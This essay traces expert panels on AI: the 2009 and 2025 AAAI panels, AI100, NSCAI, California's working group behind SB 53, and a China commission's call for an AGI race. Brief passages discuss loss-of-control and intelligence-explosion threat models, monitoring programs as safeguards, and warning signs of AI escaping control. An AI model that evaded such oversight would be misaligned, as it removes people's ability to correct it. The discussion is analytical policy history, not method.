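The 2009 panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired one on the pace of AI, public concerns and control, and David Waltz chaired one on ethics and law. Milind Tambe's group was called "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the chairs' report lists no group of that name and instead describes one on "Shorter-Term Challenges". The report also gives no estimate of when AI might reach human level or how likely that was, although the panel's terms of reference included timing.

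### Scepticism, and a request for research

In August 2009, the panel's chairs published their findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They thought the public, novelists and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary problems with AI.

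Members nevertheless agreed that more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex computer system might do would be valuable. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its different kinds, so that they could work out how likely and how dangerous each was. This is a sensible request, but if nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to study it, it's hard to see how the panel could have known that one was improbable.

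McAllester's group also recommended that researchers tell people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists were comfortable, and direct attention to problems that somebody could act on soon. But Horvitz and Selman gave little explanation for that comfort beyond describing AI's progress as "relatively graceful" and mentioning that researchers found its pace somewhat disappointing.

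The other two groups were more specific. One recommended research on privacy, on passing control smoothly between people and machines, and on programs that can explain their reasoning and admit uncertainty. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that learned about its victims over a long period and then acted in secret. The chairs knew of no such case but wanted defensive research to start before one occurred. The other, on ethics and law, discussed who should pay when an autonomous system does costly, unforeseen damage, and how people are affected by machines that appear to care about them but don't.

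Horvitz and Selman called their document an interim report and wrote that a final one was still to come. The final report seems never to have appeared. Their statement was unchanged in a 2012 reprint, and AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' report and some slides. The outreach also started badly. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage beginning with a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

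### A panel drawn from the field

Three days after that article, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended the Asilomar meeting. They had just published a book on how to build machines that act morally, so they had some interest in seeing the subject represented. But their point was fair, because the panel had reviewed research on rules for the behaviour of autonomous systems, which was roughly what machine ethicists worked on. Waltz's group itself concluded that future work should involve ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

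Choosing insiders had advantages. The panel was asking for research on verifying AI behaviour, and its members could do that research or supervise the students who would. Other computer scientists were also more likely to listen to Mitchell or Ng than to a philosopher. Grosz and Stone (2018) write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that Horvitz had intended "a largely field-internal reflection", and the membership suited that purpose.

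Having no outsiders made less sense for a panel that was going to tell the public not to worry. AI researchers had a professional interest in public calm, and Horvitz was aware of this. In a later memo he asked whether anxiety about losing control of machines might slow or shut down important research. This doesn't mean that the members were insincere. Most AI researchers in 2009 probably agreed with them, and a society that wanted to bury the subject would probably not have convened a panel on it. But readers who doubted the panel had no outsider's agreement to reassure them and, without a final report, little of its reasoning to examine.

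The panel also didn't foresee a change of opinion within its own field. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, Selman recalled the general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Members had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

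Selman's main explanation was that machines were starting to see and hear. For decades researchers had built programs that could plan and reason, assuming that somebody would supply a description of the programs' surroundings. Once computers could produce such descriptions from images and sound, many older techniques became far more useful. Much of the improvement came from neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

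The 2009 panel didn't include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio or Yann LeCun, who had kept working on neural networks while the approach was unfashionable, though one member, Andrew Ng, had begun to work on them. To fill this gap, the panel would have needed more people whose technical opinions most of their colleagues considered wrong, rather than an ethicist. A society's president who wants a group of leading researchers isn't very likely to choose such people.

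### Why it wasn't a second 1975

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly for its association with the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA, and they hoped to write something as crisp as the biologists' report. But they thought that the biologists had needed rules quickly and that AI had no comparable emergency.

Selman later gave a different explanation in his slides for why AI researchers couldn't copy the biologists. The DNA experiments had posed immediate risks, which containment and a ban on certain experiments had significantly reduced. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that the technologies inside them, such as face recognition, would be much harder to restrict because they have many harmless uses. More of his colleagues now saw human-level AI approaching, but they didn't agree on what to do about it. He found it more promising to build safeguards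 into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one.

In 2009 the chairs saw no need for anything like the Asilomar rules. About five years later, one of them saw more need for rules but doubted they would work. Even if the AAAI panel had wanted to restrict some research, it would have had no equivalent of the NIH to write the restriction into grants.

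### The One Hundred Year Study

The 2009 panel's most lasting effect was another series of panels, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). In the memo that set out the plan, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Horvitz explained that one study couldn't deal with everything the AAAI group had raised. He proposed a permanent programme to Stanford University in early 2014. Stanford accepted that June, and AI100 began later that year.

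A standing committee runs AI100 and recruits a new study panel about every five years. The memo listed 18 possible topics, from privacy to consciousness. One was loss of control, where Horvitz asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. He wanted anxieties addressed "even if they are unwarranted", either by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by finding ways to make them less likely. This was more open than the 2009 outreach plan, in which researchers would tell the public a conclusion they had already reached.

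Four of the seven members of the first standing committee, and five of the 17 members of the first study panel, had sat on the AAAI panel. One of the five, Peter Stone of the University of Texas, chaired the study panel. The study panel also had experts in law, economics and political science, but Stone and Barbara Grosz, who chaired the standing committee, conceded that it was less diverse by field and geography than they had wanted. They blamed a shortened timetable. The committee had planned to spend several years on preparation but gave that up because AI was entering daily life so quickly.

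The AI100 study panel published its report in September 2016. It covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030 and left out military uses. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It advised governments to hire people who understood AI and to spend more on research into its fairness, security, privacy and social effects. It also warned that poorly informed regulation that stifles innovation could be a "tragic mistake".

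Unlike its predecessor, this panel reached governments fairly quickly. According to Grosz and Stone, its report helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office and the resulting reports. In February 2017, Finland's prime minister announced a national AI strategy and invited Stone to speak at the event. AI100 had no formal role in government, but officials were already looking for advice on AI, and its report was readable and written by well-known people.

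### The 2025 panel

Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, convened the second presidential panel. She chose 24 experienced AI researchers, seven of whom, including Horvitz and Selman, had been on the 2009 panel. As she explains in her introduction to the report, AAAI (2025), the panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online, with monthly calls and one full-day meeting in January. Another 15 people contributed to particular chapters.

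Most members worked at universities, and a few at companies such as Microsoft and Sony. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an employer, although two of the 15 extra contributors worked at Google. Those three companies were building some of the most capable models, so the members had less direct knowledge of what was about to be released. But the panel avoided one conflict of interest, because no member's company was raising money on the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of what human minds can.

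The report has 17 chapters on subjects such as reasoning, AI agents, hardware and geopolitics. Rossi wanted policy makers and funding agencies to read it, but it contains more research questions than instructions for them. In the chapter on evaluation, Karen Myers of the research institute SRI asks for a "science of evaluation", with methods for testing agents that act in the world and for monitoring systems that change after release. She notes that 75% of the panel's survey respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back AI research.

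Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the chapter on ethics and safety, which differs strikingly from the 2009 report. They take seriously the argument that machines more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that we might be unable to stop them. They ask what the early warning signs of AI escaping human control would be. They also call for continuous oversight and clearer responsibility, and write that the world lacks the technical and regulatory means to deal with AI's risks. In their account, AI researchers had learned to avoid speculating about the future because earlier overpromising had damaged the field's credibility and funding. They add that five years earlier most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with instructions in plain English, which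 developers now do.

AAAI (2025) took up one theme of the report when it answered a US government call for comments. It asked that funding for basic research support many different approaches to AI, not just large language models. It cited neural networks as a precedent, since researchers had undervalued them before they became central to the field.

### The 76%

The panel also surveyed the AAAI community, and 475 people responded. About a fifth were students. Two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America.

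In the survey's best-known result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reports that 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but that 82% thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. Van der Weij's summary on the forum LessWrong adds that 77% put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

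Journalists and campaigners soon used the figure in arguments about the AI industry. Fortune (2025) contrasted it with the forecasts of OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and wrote that a majority of academics in the field appeared sceptical. *AI's False Gods* (2025), from AI Now, a research institute critical of large technology companies, cited the survey in arguing that talk of AGI hides the shallowness of existing models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the finding to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, confusing the panel with the people it surveyed.

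The survey doesn't fully support that claim. Its respondents volunteered, and Rossi's introduction gives the number who answered but not the number invited. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. Alan Mackworth, who chaired the chapter on AI with a body, warned readers there about self-selection. In the ethics chapter, nearly all the percentages work out to whole numbers of people if 160 answered. If a similar number answered the questions on AGI, the 76% would be about 120 people.

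AAAI's community may also lean towards scepticism. Many of its members have spent their careers on methods other than neural networks, such as symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought at least half of a system's techniques would have to be symbolic for it to reason at a human level. They may be right, and researchers at AI companies have their own reasons to expect scaling to work. But anyone who discounts Altman's forecast because of his interests has reason to discount these respondents' views too, though by less.

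### Expectations and later events

The 2009 panel did best on the subjects it considered ordinary. Its warning about malicious software eventually came true. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Waltz's group had worried about machines that seem to care. Sixteen years later, Conitzer and Russell asked whether AI systems for children should need a review for psychological harm, and cited a mother's lawsuit blaming a chatbot for her son's suicide.

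AI100 underestimated general AI systems and overestimated a specialised one, the self-driving vehicle. Its 2016 panel expected self-driving vehicles to be commonplace soon, and thought that every new application of AI would take years of specialised research. Two years later Grosz and Stone wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". By 2023 people were using a single language model to translate, write software and draft contracts. Driverless taxis still ran only in parts of a few cities, and although they have spread since, they are far from commonplace. These mistakes are understandable, because the members had spent decades watching general methods fall short.

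It is still unclear in late 2026 whether the 76% were right, and this may be hard to settle even in retrospect. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, and "current approaches" keep changing. When the survey came out, developers were already supplementing larger training runs by having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. If this leads to AGI, some respondents will conclude that scaling worked and others that it took a new idea. The panel's list of weaknesses would make a better test. According to The Decoder, it included poor long-term planning and an inability to keep learning after training. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks, which should count somewhat against the sceptics, but that is only one item on the list.

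The 2009 panel's members can still say that nothing like the intelligence explosion Good described has happened. AI companies now use their models to write much of the code for the next ones, which is a step in that direction, but people still decide what to build. In September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on an intelligence explosion. That they take the possibility seriously doesn't make it likely, and Pachocki and Clark work for companies that benefit when investors expect very powerful AI. But the 2009 panel planned to reassure the public on the assumption that AI scientists were comfortable and the fear came from outsiders, and that is no longer true.

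## Two panels whose advice became law

In 2018 Congress created a commission to advise it on AI and national security. In 2024 California's governor asked three academics how the state should regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Unlike the AAAI panels, both groups were advising at a government's request. Legislators wrote many of the commission's recommendations into law in under three years, and many of the Californian group's within a year. The commission included several technology executives and drafted bills, while the Californian group was mostly academics and drafted none.

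### The commissioners and who chose them

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defence authorization act for the 2019 fiscal year, part of the annual legislation that sets Pentagon policy. The American Institute of Physics names Elise Stefanik, a Republican congresswoman from New York, as the key lawmaker behind the provision. The commission had to consider how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs, and report to the president and Congress. It had $10 million from the Pentagon's budget and was due to close in October 2020, but Congress later extended it by a year.

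The defence secretary chose two of the 15 commissioners and the commerce secretary chose one. The chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees chose the other 12, one each. Inside Defense worked out from congressional records who had picked whom. Five of the commissioners had close ties to companies that sold cloud computing or AI to the government, or wanted to.

| Commissioner | Position | Chosen by |
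|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chair) | Former chief executive of Google, still an adviser to its parent company | Republican chair, House Armed Services Committee |
| Eric Horvitz | Director of Microsoft's research laboratories | Senior Democrat, House Armed Services Committee |
| Andrew Moore | Head of AI at Google Cloud | Defense Department |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services | Republican chair, House Energy and Commerce Committee |
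| Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle | Republican chair, House Intelligence Committee |

Gilman Louie, a venture capitalist, sat on advisory boards at Google and the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was the vice chair. Most of the others came from universities, research laboratories or the intelligence world, including the head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund. Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator with a fellowship at the Open Society Foundations, was the only commissioner from a civil society group.

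### Drafting bills along with the advice

NSCAI's final report was due in March 2021, but the commissioners decided to publish recommendations every quarter, as soon as they felt sure of them. They released the first set, *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), while Congress was working on its authorizations and spending for the next fiscal year. It lists the agencies that should get new money and the amount for each, and ends with an appendix of legislative language. The *Final Report* says the commissioners again supplied draft legislative text, along with executive orders for the president to sign.

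This saves congressional staff a lot of work. Before a recommendation can become law, somebody has to decide which agency will run the programme, who will sit on its board, when it will report and whether it needs new money. A busy staff member may put off a proposal that leaves these decisions open.

The commission also had allies on the committee that writes the House version of the defence act. Stefanik helped put its early recommendations into the act for 2021. For the 2022 act, she and Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on technology, offered 11 amendments based on NSCAI's work, and the committee adopted them by voice vote, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

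In The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*, former NSCAI spokesperson Tara Rigler said that lawmakers had incorporated 19 of the commission's recommendations into the 2021 act. That is probably a fair count of matching provisions, but some of them had other origins. The act's largest AI component was the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research. Senator Martin Heinrich had introduced a bill with a similar purpose in May 2019, ten months before NSCAI's first set of recommendations. Inside Defense reported that a colleague had named Heinrich to NSCAI but withdrew the choice after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that he couldn't serve.

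Some of the changes didn't last. NSCAI wanted the director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to report directly to the defence secretary. Congress agreed (MeriTalk, *Reps. Langevin, Stefanik Incorporating AI Recommendations, Growing Workforce in FY 2022 NDAA*), but in 2022 the Pentagon merged the centre into a new office under the deputy secretary.

### Research money, asked for and granted

NSCAI's first recommendation was that Congress double AI research funding outside defence to $2 billion for the 2021 fiscal year. The commissioners had good evidence of unmet demand, since in 2018 NSF had funded $165 million of core AI research and turned away another $185 million of highly rated proposals for lack of money. They asked for $450 million more for NSF, $300 million for the Energy Department, $125 million for NIH, $75 million for NASA, $50 million for the standards agency NIST and $100 million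 for fellowships. That adds up to $1.1 billion, slightly more than the "approximately $1 billion" in their text. They insisted on new money because agencies can appear to raise AI spending by relabelling existing projects.

Congress passed the 2021 defence act on 1 January 2021, overriding a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to AI. For that fiscal year, the act authorised $868 million for AI at NSF, $200 million at the Energy Department, $64 million at NIST and $10 million for an AI centre at the weather and oceans agency, about $1.14 billion in all. It set no AI figure for NIH or NASA, though both could pay for AI research from their general budgets. Congress still had to appropriate the money, and Trump had already signed the 2021 spending law five days before the act passed.

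The commission then asked for much more. The *Funding Recommendation Table* in NSCAI's final report proposes $2 billion for AI research outside defence in 2022, doubling every year to $32 billion in 2026, which is more than three times NSF's entire recent budget. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field, put actual spending at about $1.7 billion in 2022, close to the request, and $1.8 billion in 2023, less than half of the $4 billion requested.

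The second recommendation was for a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give university researchers computing power and government data that only large companies could otherwise afford. NSCAI asked Congress to set up a task force that would write a plan within 180 days, and to provide $25 million for the first year of a pilot. Congress created the task force but not the pilot. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) required the task force to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of the resource as well as propose a roadmap, which left open whether to build it at all.

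The task force reported in January 2023 and asked for $2.6 billion over six years. NSF launched a pilot on President Biden's orders in January 2024, almost four years after NSCAI's recommendation. The pilot used money NSF already had and computing time that companies donated.

NSCAI wasn't the only source of the idea. Its memo cites a similar call from 22 universities, which John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had published that month. In its *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*, their institute, Stanford HAI, claims a leading role in shaping the legislation.

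Congress provided more for computer chips than the commission requested. The commission's final report asked for $15 billion in grants for chip manufacturing, and in August 2022 Congress appropriated $39 billion for manufacturing incentives. The report also sought $7 billion over five years for a national semiconductor research centre and a chip packaging programme. Congress provided $11 billion for a group of Commerce Department research programmes that included both. It is hard to credit NSCAI with the extra money, because a worldwide chip shortage had stopped car factories, the industry was lobbying hard, and members of both parties feared relying on Taiwan. These pressures favoured what the commission had recommended for chips, but they were much weaker for university AI research.

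### EPIC v. NSCAI

For its first year, NSCAI worked almost entirely in private. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and open government. The commission did not announce any of these meetings in the Federal Register or open them to the public. Commissioners and staff also received more than 100 briefings. EPIC asked for the records and for access to future meetings, and sued in September 2019 when it got neither.

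The case turned on what sort of body Congress had created. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) makes agencies release existing records to people who request them, while FACA's openness rules bind advisory committees even if nobody asks. The government argued that NSCAI was not an agency and so owed EPIC nothing under FOIA. McFadden (2019), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, rejected this. Judge Trevor McFadden pointed out that FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and that Congress had used nearly the same words for NSCAI. (When Trump signed the law, the White House (2018) had objected to that very phrase in a statement on the act's constitutional problems.)

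After losing, the government reversed its argument and said that because NSCAI was an agency, it couldn't also be an advisory committee under FACA. In June 2020 McFadden, again for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), held that it was both, because it met FACA's definition and Congress could apply both laws to one body. In the same defence act, Congress had exempted a commission on cybersecurity from both laws by name, so it evidently knew how to write an exemption and had given NSCAI none.

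As a fallback, the government argued that FACA's exemption for federal employees applied, though it covers part-time employees only if they are permanent. The commissioners were formally federal employees, but they had day jobs and met as a full body every other month, and Congress had created the commission as a temporary organisation. McFadden concluded that they were neither permanent nor part-time in the sense FACA requires. If he had agreed with the government, agencies could have avoided FACA by briefly employing outside advisers.

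EPIC won the release of many records and some open meetings. NSCAI released records about once a month from January 2020, including working-group material and emails from Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore. After the second ruling it held public meetings, and at the last one, on 1 March 2021, the commissioners approved their final report. The parties settled that July. In Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021), EPIC said it had forced the commission to open "key meetings".

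The effect on the advice is less clear. EPIC used the new openness to ask for binding legal limits on how government uses AI. The commissioners recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems, but no outright limits, and they declined to support a ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI had also published its proposals on research funding and the NAIRR in March 2020, more than two months before the FACA ruling, so the public could not watch the commissioners agree on the recommendations that went into the next defence act.

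### Commissioners with something to sell

People objected to the membership as soon as the government announced it. In C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), Kelsey Atherton wrote that most commissioners were already developing or buying the technology, and that Google in effect had two seats, Schmidt's and Moore's. He predicted that the commission's conclusions would suit the technology sector and the intelligence services. Employees at Google, Microsoft and Amazon had recently protested against military contracts, and Atherton noted that nobody on the commission seemed likely to share their doubts.

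The most obvious conflict of interest concerned cloud computing. While Jassy and Catz served together, Amazon and Oracle were fighting in court over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon later abandoned that contract, and in December 2022 it split a replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, the four companies with executives on the commission. They were also the largest American cloud providers, so the award isn't evidence that the seats helped them.

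The plan for the NAIRR raised a subtler problem, because it would have made university AI researchers customers of the commissioners' employers. NSCAI advised against a government-run data centre because of the start-up costs, and recommended cloud services provided through partnerships with companies. That might well have been the fastest way to get computers to researchers. But the research institutes AI Now and Data & Society objected in 2021 that the resource could entrench the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset.

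Schmidt attracted the most criticism because he also invested in AI. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. It found no sign that he had broken any rules, and his spokesperson said he had followed all of them. The records that EPIC obtained show that he filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, but it went to government ethics officials, so the public couldn't compare his advice to spend billions more on AI with his investments.

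The commissioners defended themselves by saying they had listened widely. In their final report, they described hundreds of discussions and said they had consulted ethicists, academics and entrepreneurs as well as soldiers and diplomats. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the commission was too narrow, but it doesn't address anyone's financial interests. A more persuasive argument would be that most people who understood large AI systems in 2018 worked for companies that sold them, though Congress could still have appointed more academics who didn't work for those companies.

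### A veto and a request for advice

California's panel began with a failed bill, Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have applied to AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, hire outside auditors and refrain from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The attorney general could have sued them, and some first violations would have carried penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

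The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that it singled out the largest models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. The same day, he announced that three academics would help the state develop them.

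One was Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had campaigned for the research cloud. The others were Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Researchers at their three institutions did much of the writing. The group had no statutory basis, no power and no enforceable deadline.

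The panel had no executives from the big AI companies, but Li had a stake in the debate. She had published an article against SB 1047 that August and had recently founded World Labs, an AI start-up whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had fought the bill. Supporters of SB 1047 could reasonably suspect that Newsom had chosen a critic so that the issue would be dropped.

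The draft report of March 2025 didn't bear this out. The group took no position on any bill, but it wrote that AI companies disclosed too little about their safety practices and that governments shouldn't wait for a disaster before acting. It accepted comments for three weeks. Anthropic, for example, welcomed the emphasis on openness and pointed out that no law required companies like itself to have or publish a safety policy. The final report, published on 17 June, added that evidence had grown even since March that AI models could help novices with chemical or biological weapons and that people might lose control of the models.

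### From the working group's report to SB 53

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which would protect whistleblowers at AI companies and plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Three weeks after the final report, he expanded the bill and promoted the new version as based on the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

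| Working group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose their safety and security practices and their tests | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it; developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| They should disclose how they acquire training data | Left out |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with legal protection for researchers who do so in good faith | Large developers must say how far outside evaluators took part, but needn't use any; no protection for the researchers |
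| Whistleblowers need protection, even when no law has been broken | Covers employees who work on serious safety risks; large developers must offer an anonymous channel |
| Government should collect reports of harmful incidents | Developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public can report too |
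| Thresholds should be adaptable and shouldn't rest on company size alone | More than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue; a state department reviews the definitions annually |

The biggest omission was independent checking. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire outside auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed this before the final vote. The public can read a company's account of its own tests but has no assurance that anyone else has checked it. SB 53 does forbid companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

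The revenue test also fits poorly with the report, which cautioned against classifying developers by size because a small company can train a powerful model. Legislators wanted to spare start-ups the paperwork, but a company below the revenue line still has to publish basic reports and disclose critical incidents.

The legislature added several details that the working group had left open. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must regularly send the emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters if a company doesn't release its best model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty could have been $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing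 power.

### Why legislators acted

The Californian group wrote no legislative text but arguably had more effect on private companies than NSCAI did, so drafting can't be the main reason both panels succeeded. Wiener's staff knew the subject from the fight over SB 1047 and could turn principles into clauses themselves. NSCAI's drafts probably mattered more because its recommendations covered dozens of agencies and programmes, many of them too minor for a member of Congress to spend weeks on.

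The panels' members helped in less obvious ways than by providing expertise. Opponents of SB 1047 would have found it awkward to dismiss a report that Li had led. The executives on NSCAI made the biggest technology companies unlikely to fight its recommendations. The drawback may have been advice that their companies found easy to accept. NSCAI mostly asked the government to spend more, and several large AI developers already published safety policies much like those that SB 53 requires.

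Timing mattered a great deal. NSCAI could count on Congress passing a defence act every year, and a crisis pushed Congress to go far beyond the panel's advice on chip funding. On 1 July 2025, the US Senate removed an obstacle to California's legislation by voting 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Wiener expanded SB 53 eight days later.

But the best explanation is probably who asked for the advice. California's legislature hasn't overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years, so any AI bill depended on Newsom. He had commissioned the report, so he would have had trouble vetoing a bill that followed it. In Washington the decision lay with Congress, which overrode Trump's veto of the defence act. Members of the armed services committees had created NSCAI, appointed some of its commissioners and then written its recommendations into their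 own bill. The AAAI panels had no comparable sponsor. But these are only two cases, both successes, so they can't show how often a panel with a powerful sponsor still fails.

A sponsor's support achieved the most when the advice cost little to carry out. Both panels' laws included a plan for public computing power, but legislators approved the planning and left the funding for later. Congress set up a task force to plan the NAIRR. California's SB 53 calls for a consortium to propose a design for CalCompute by January 2027, but that section takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

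## Panels asked to plan for artificial general intelligence

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China advised Congress to pay for a race to AGI, which would cost far more than a plan for university computers. The commissioners could recommend this national goal without having to find the money. Congress passed no law to start the race in the following year, but in December 2025 it ordered the Pentagon to form a committee of its own senior officials to prepare for AGI. These officials control a great deal of money, but they have to fit AGI in among everything else they run.

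### A China commission's first recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Unlike NSCAI, it is permanent and reports every year. The Democratic and Republican leaders of the House and Senate each choose three commissioners, so neither party has a majority.

The first of the 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report and its recommendations. AI was one of many subjects in the report, and only one of the commission's six public hearings was about emerging technologies. The others covered subjects such as unsafe consumer goods and Chinese stockpiling.

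The commissioners wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels that put government orders ahead of commercial ones. A chipmaker that couldn't fill both a DX order and an online retailer's order on time would have to fill the DX order first.

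The commissioners' recommendation included no funding amount, lead agency or target date, whereas NSCAI had told Congress how much to give each agency. It was also unclear what would count as AGI. The commissioners defined it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain, but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that only equalled people would therefore meet just the first part of the definition.

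### Was there a race to win?

When the report came out, one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, said that China was racing towards AGI. The 793-page report doesn't support his claim. It mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the American programme. The commissioners described China's long-standing wish to lead the world in AI, but the Chinese government's best-known statement of that wish, a plan from 2017, set targets for the size of the AI industry and promised laws and ethical rules for it. A government can want all that without trying to build a machine that outdoes people at everything. Still, a seven-year-old public document is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024, so it doesn't prove that Helberg was wrong.

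The report also has some basic mistakes. The commissioners referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, which is a company, as a closed model. These mistakes suggest that nobody who knew much about AI had checked the draft, though they don't refute the recommendation. Helberg was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells AI to the military.

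Critics worried more that the proposed American crash programme would give Chinese leaders a strong reason to start racing, if they hadn't already decided to. Some compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded more missiles because the Soviet Union was supposedly ahead. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. Even if the United States won, its lead might not last. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after the first American one, with the help of stolen designs.

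In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI, raised a different objection with two co-authors, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argued that China would be unlikely to let the United States build a decisive weapon and might sabotage the project. This objection is harder to answer than the one about starting a race, because it holds even if China is already racing.

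Two commissioners defended the idea in an interview with Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken, who had suggested it to his colleagues, thought that everyone was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on intelligence agencies for a warning. On this view, the commission didn't need proof that China was racing towards AGI, because the United States could lose by waiting for it.

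The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a good example in January 2025, when it released a model that came close to the best American ones. Its founder had said that AGI was his goal, though a company's ambition isn't a state programme. But Kuiken's reasoning would justify a crash programme for almost any technology that a rival might be developing in secret, so it isn't enough on its own to establish that AGI is worth the cost and danger.

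Axios also asked about the fear that people could lose control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks and said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. That is a reason to prefer an American AGI if people can control it, but it doesn't address the fear that they couldn't, whoever built it. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

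### After the recommendation

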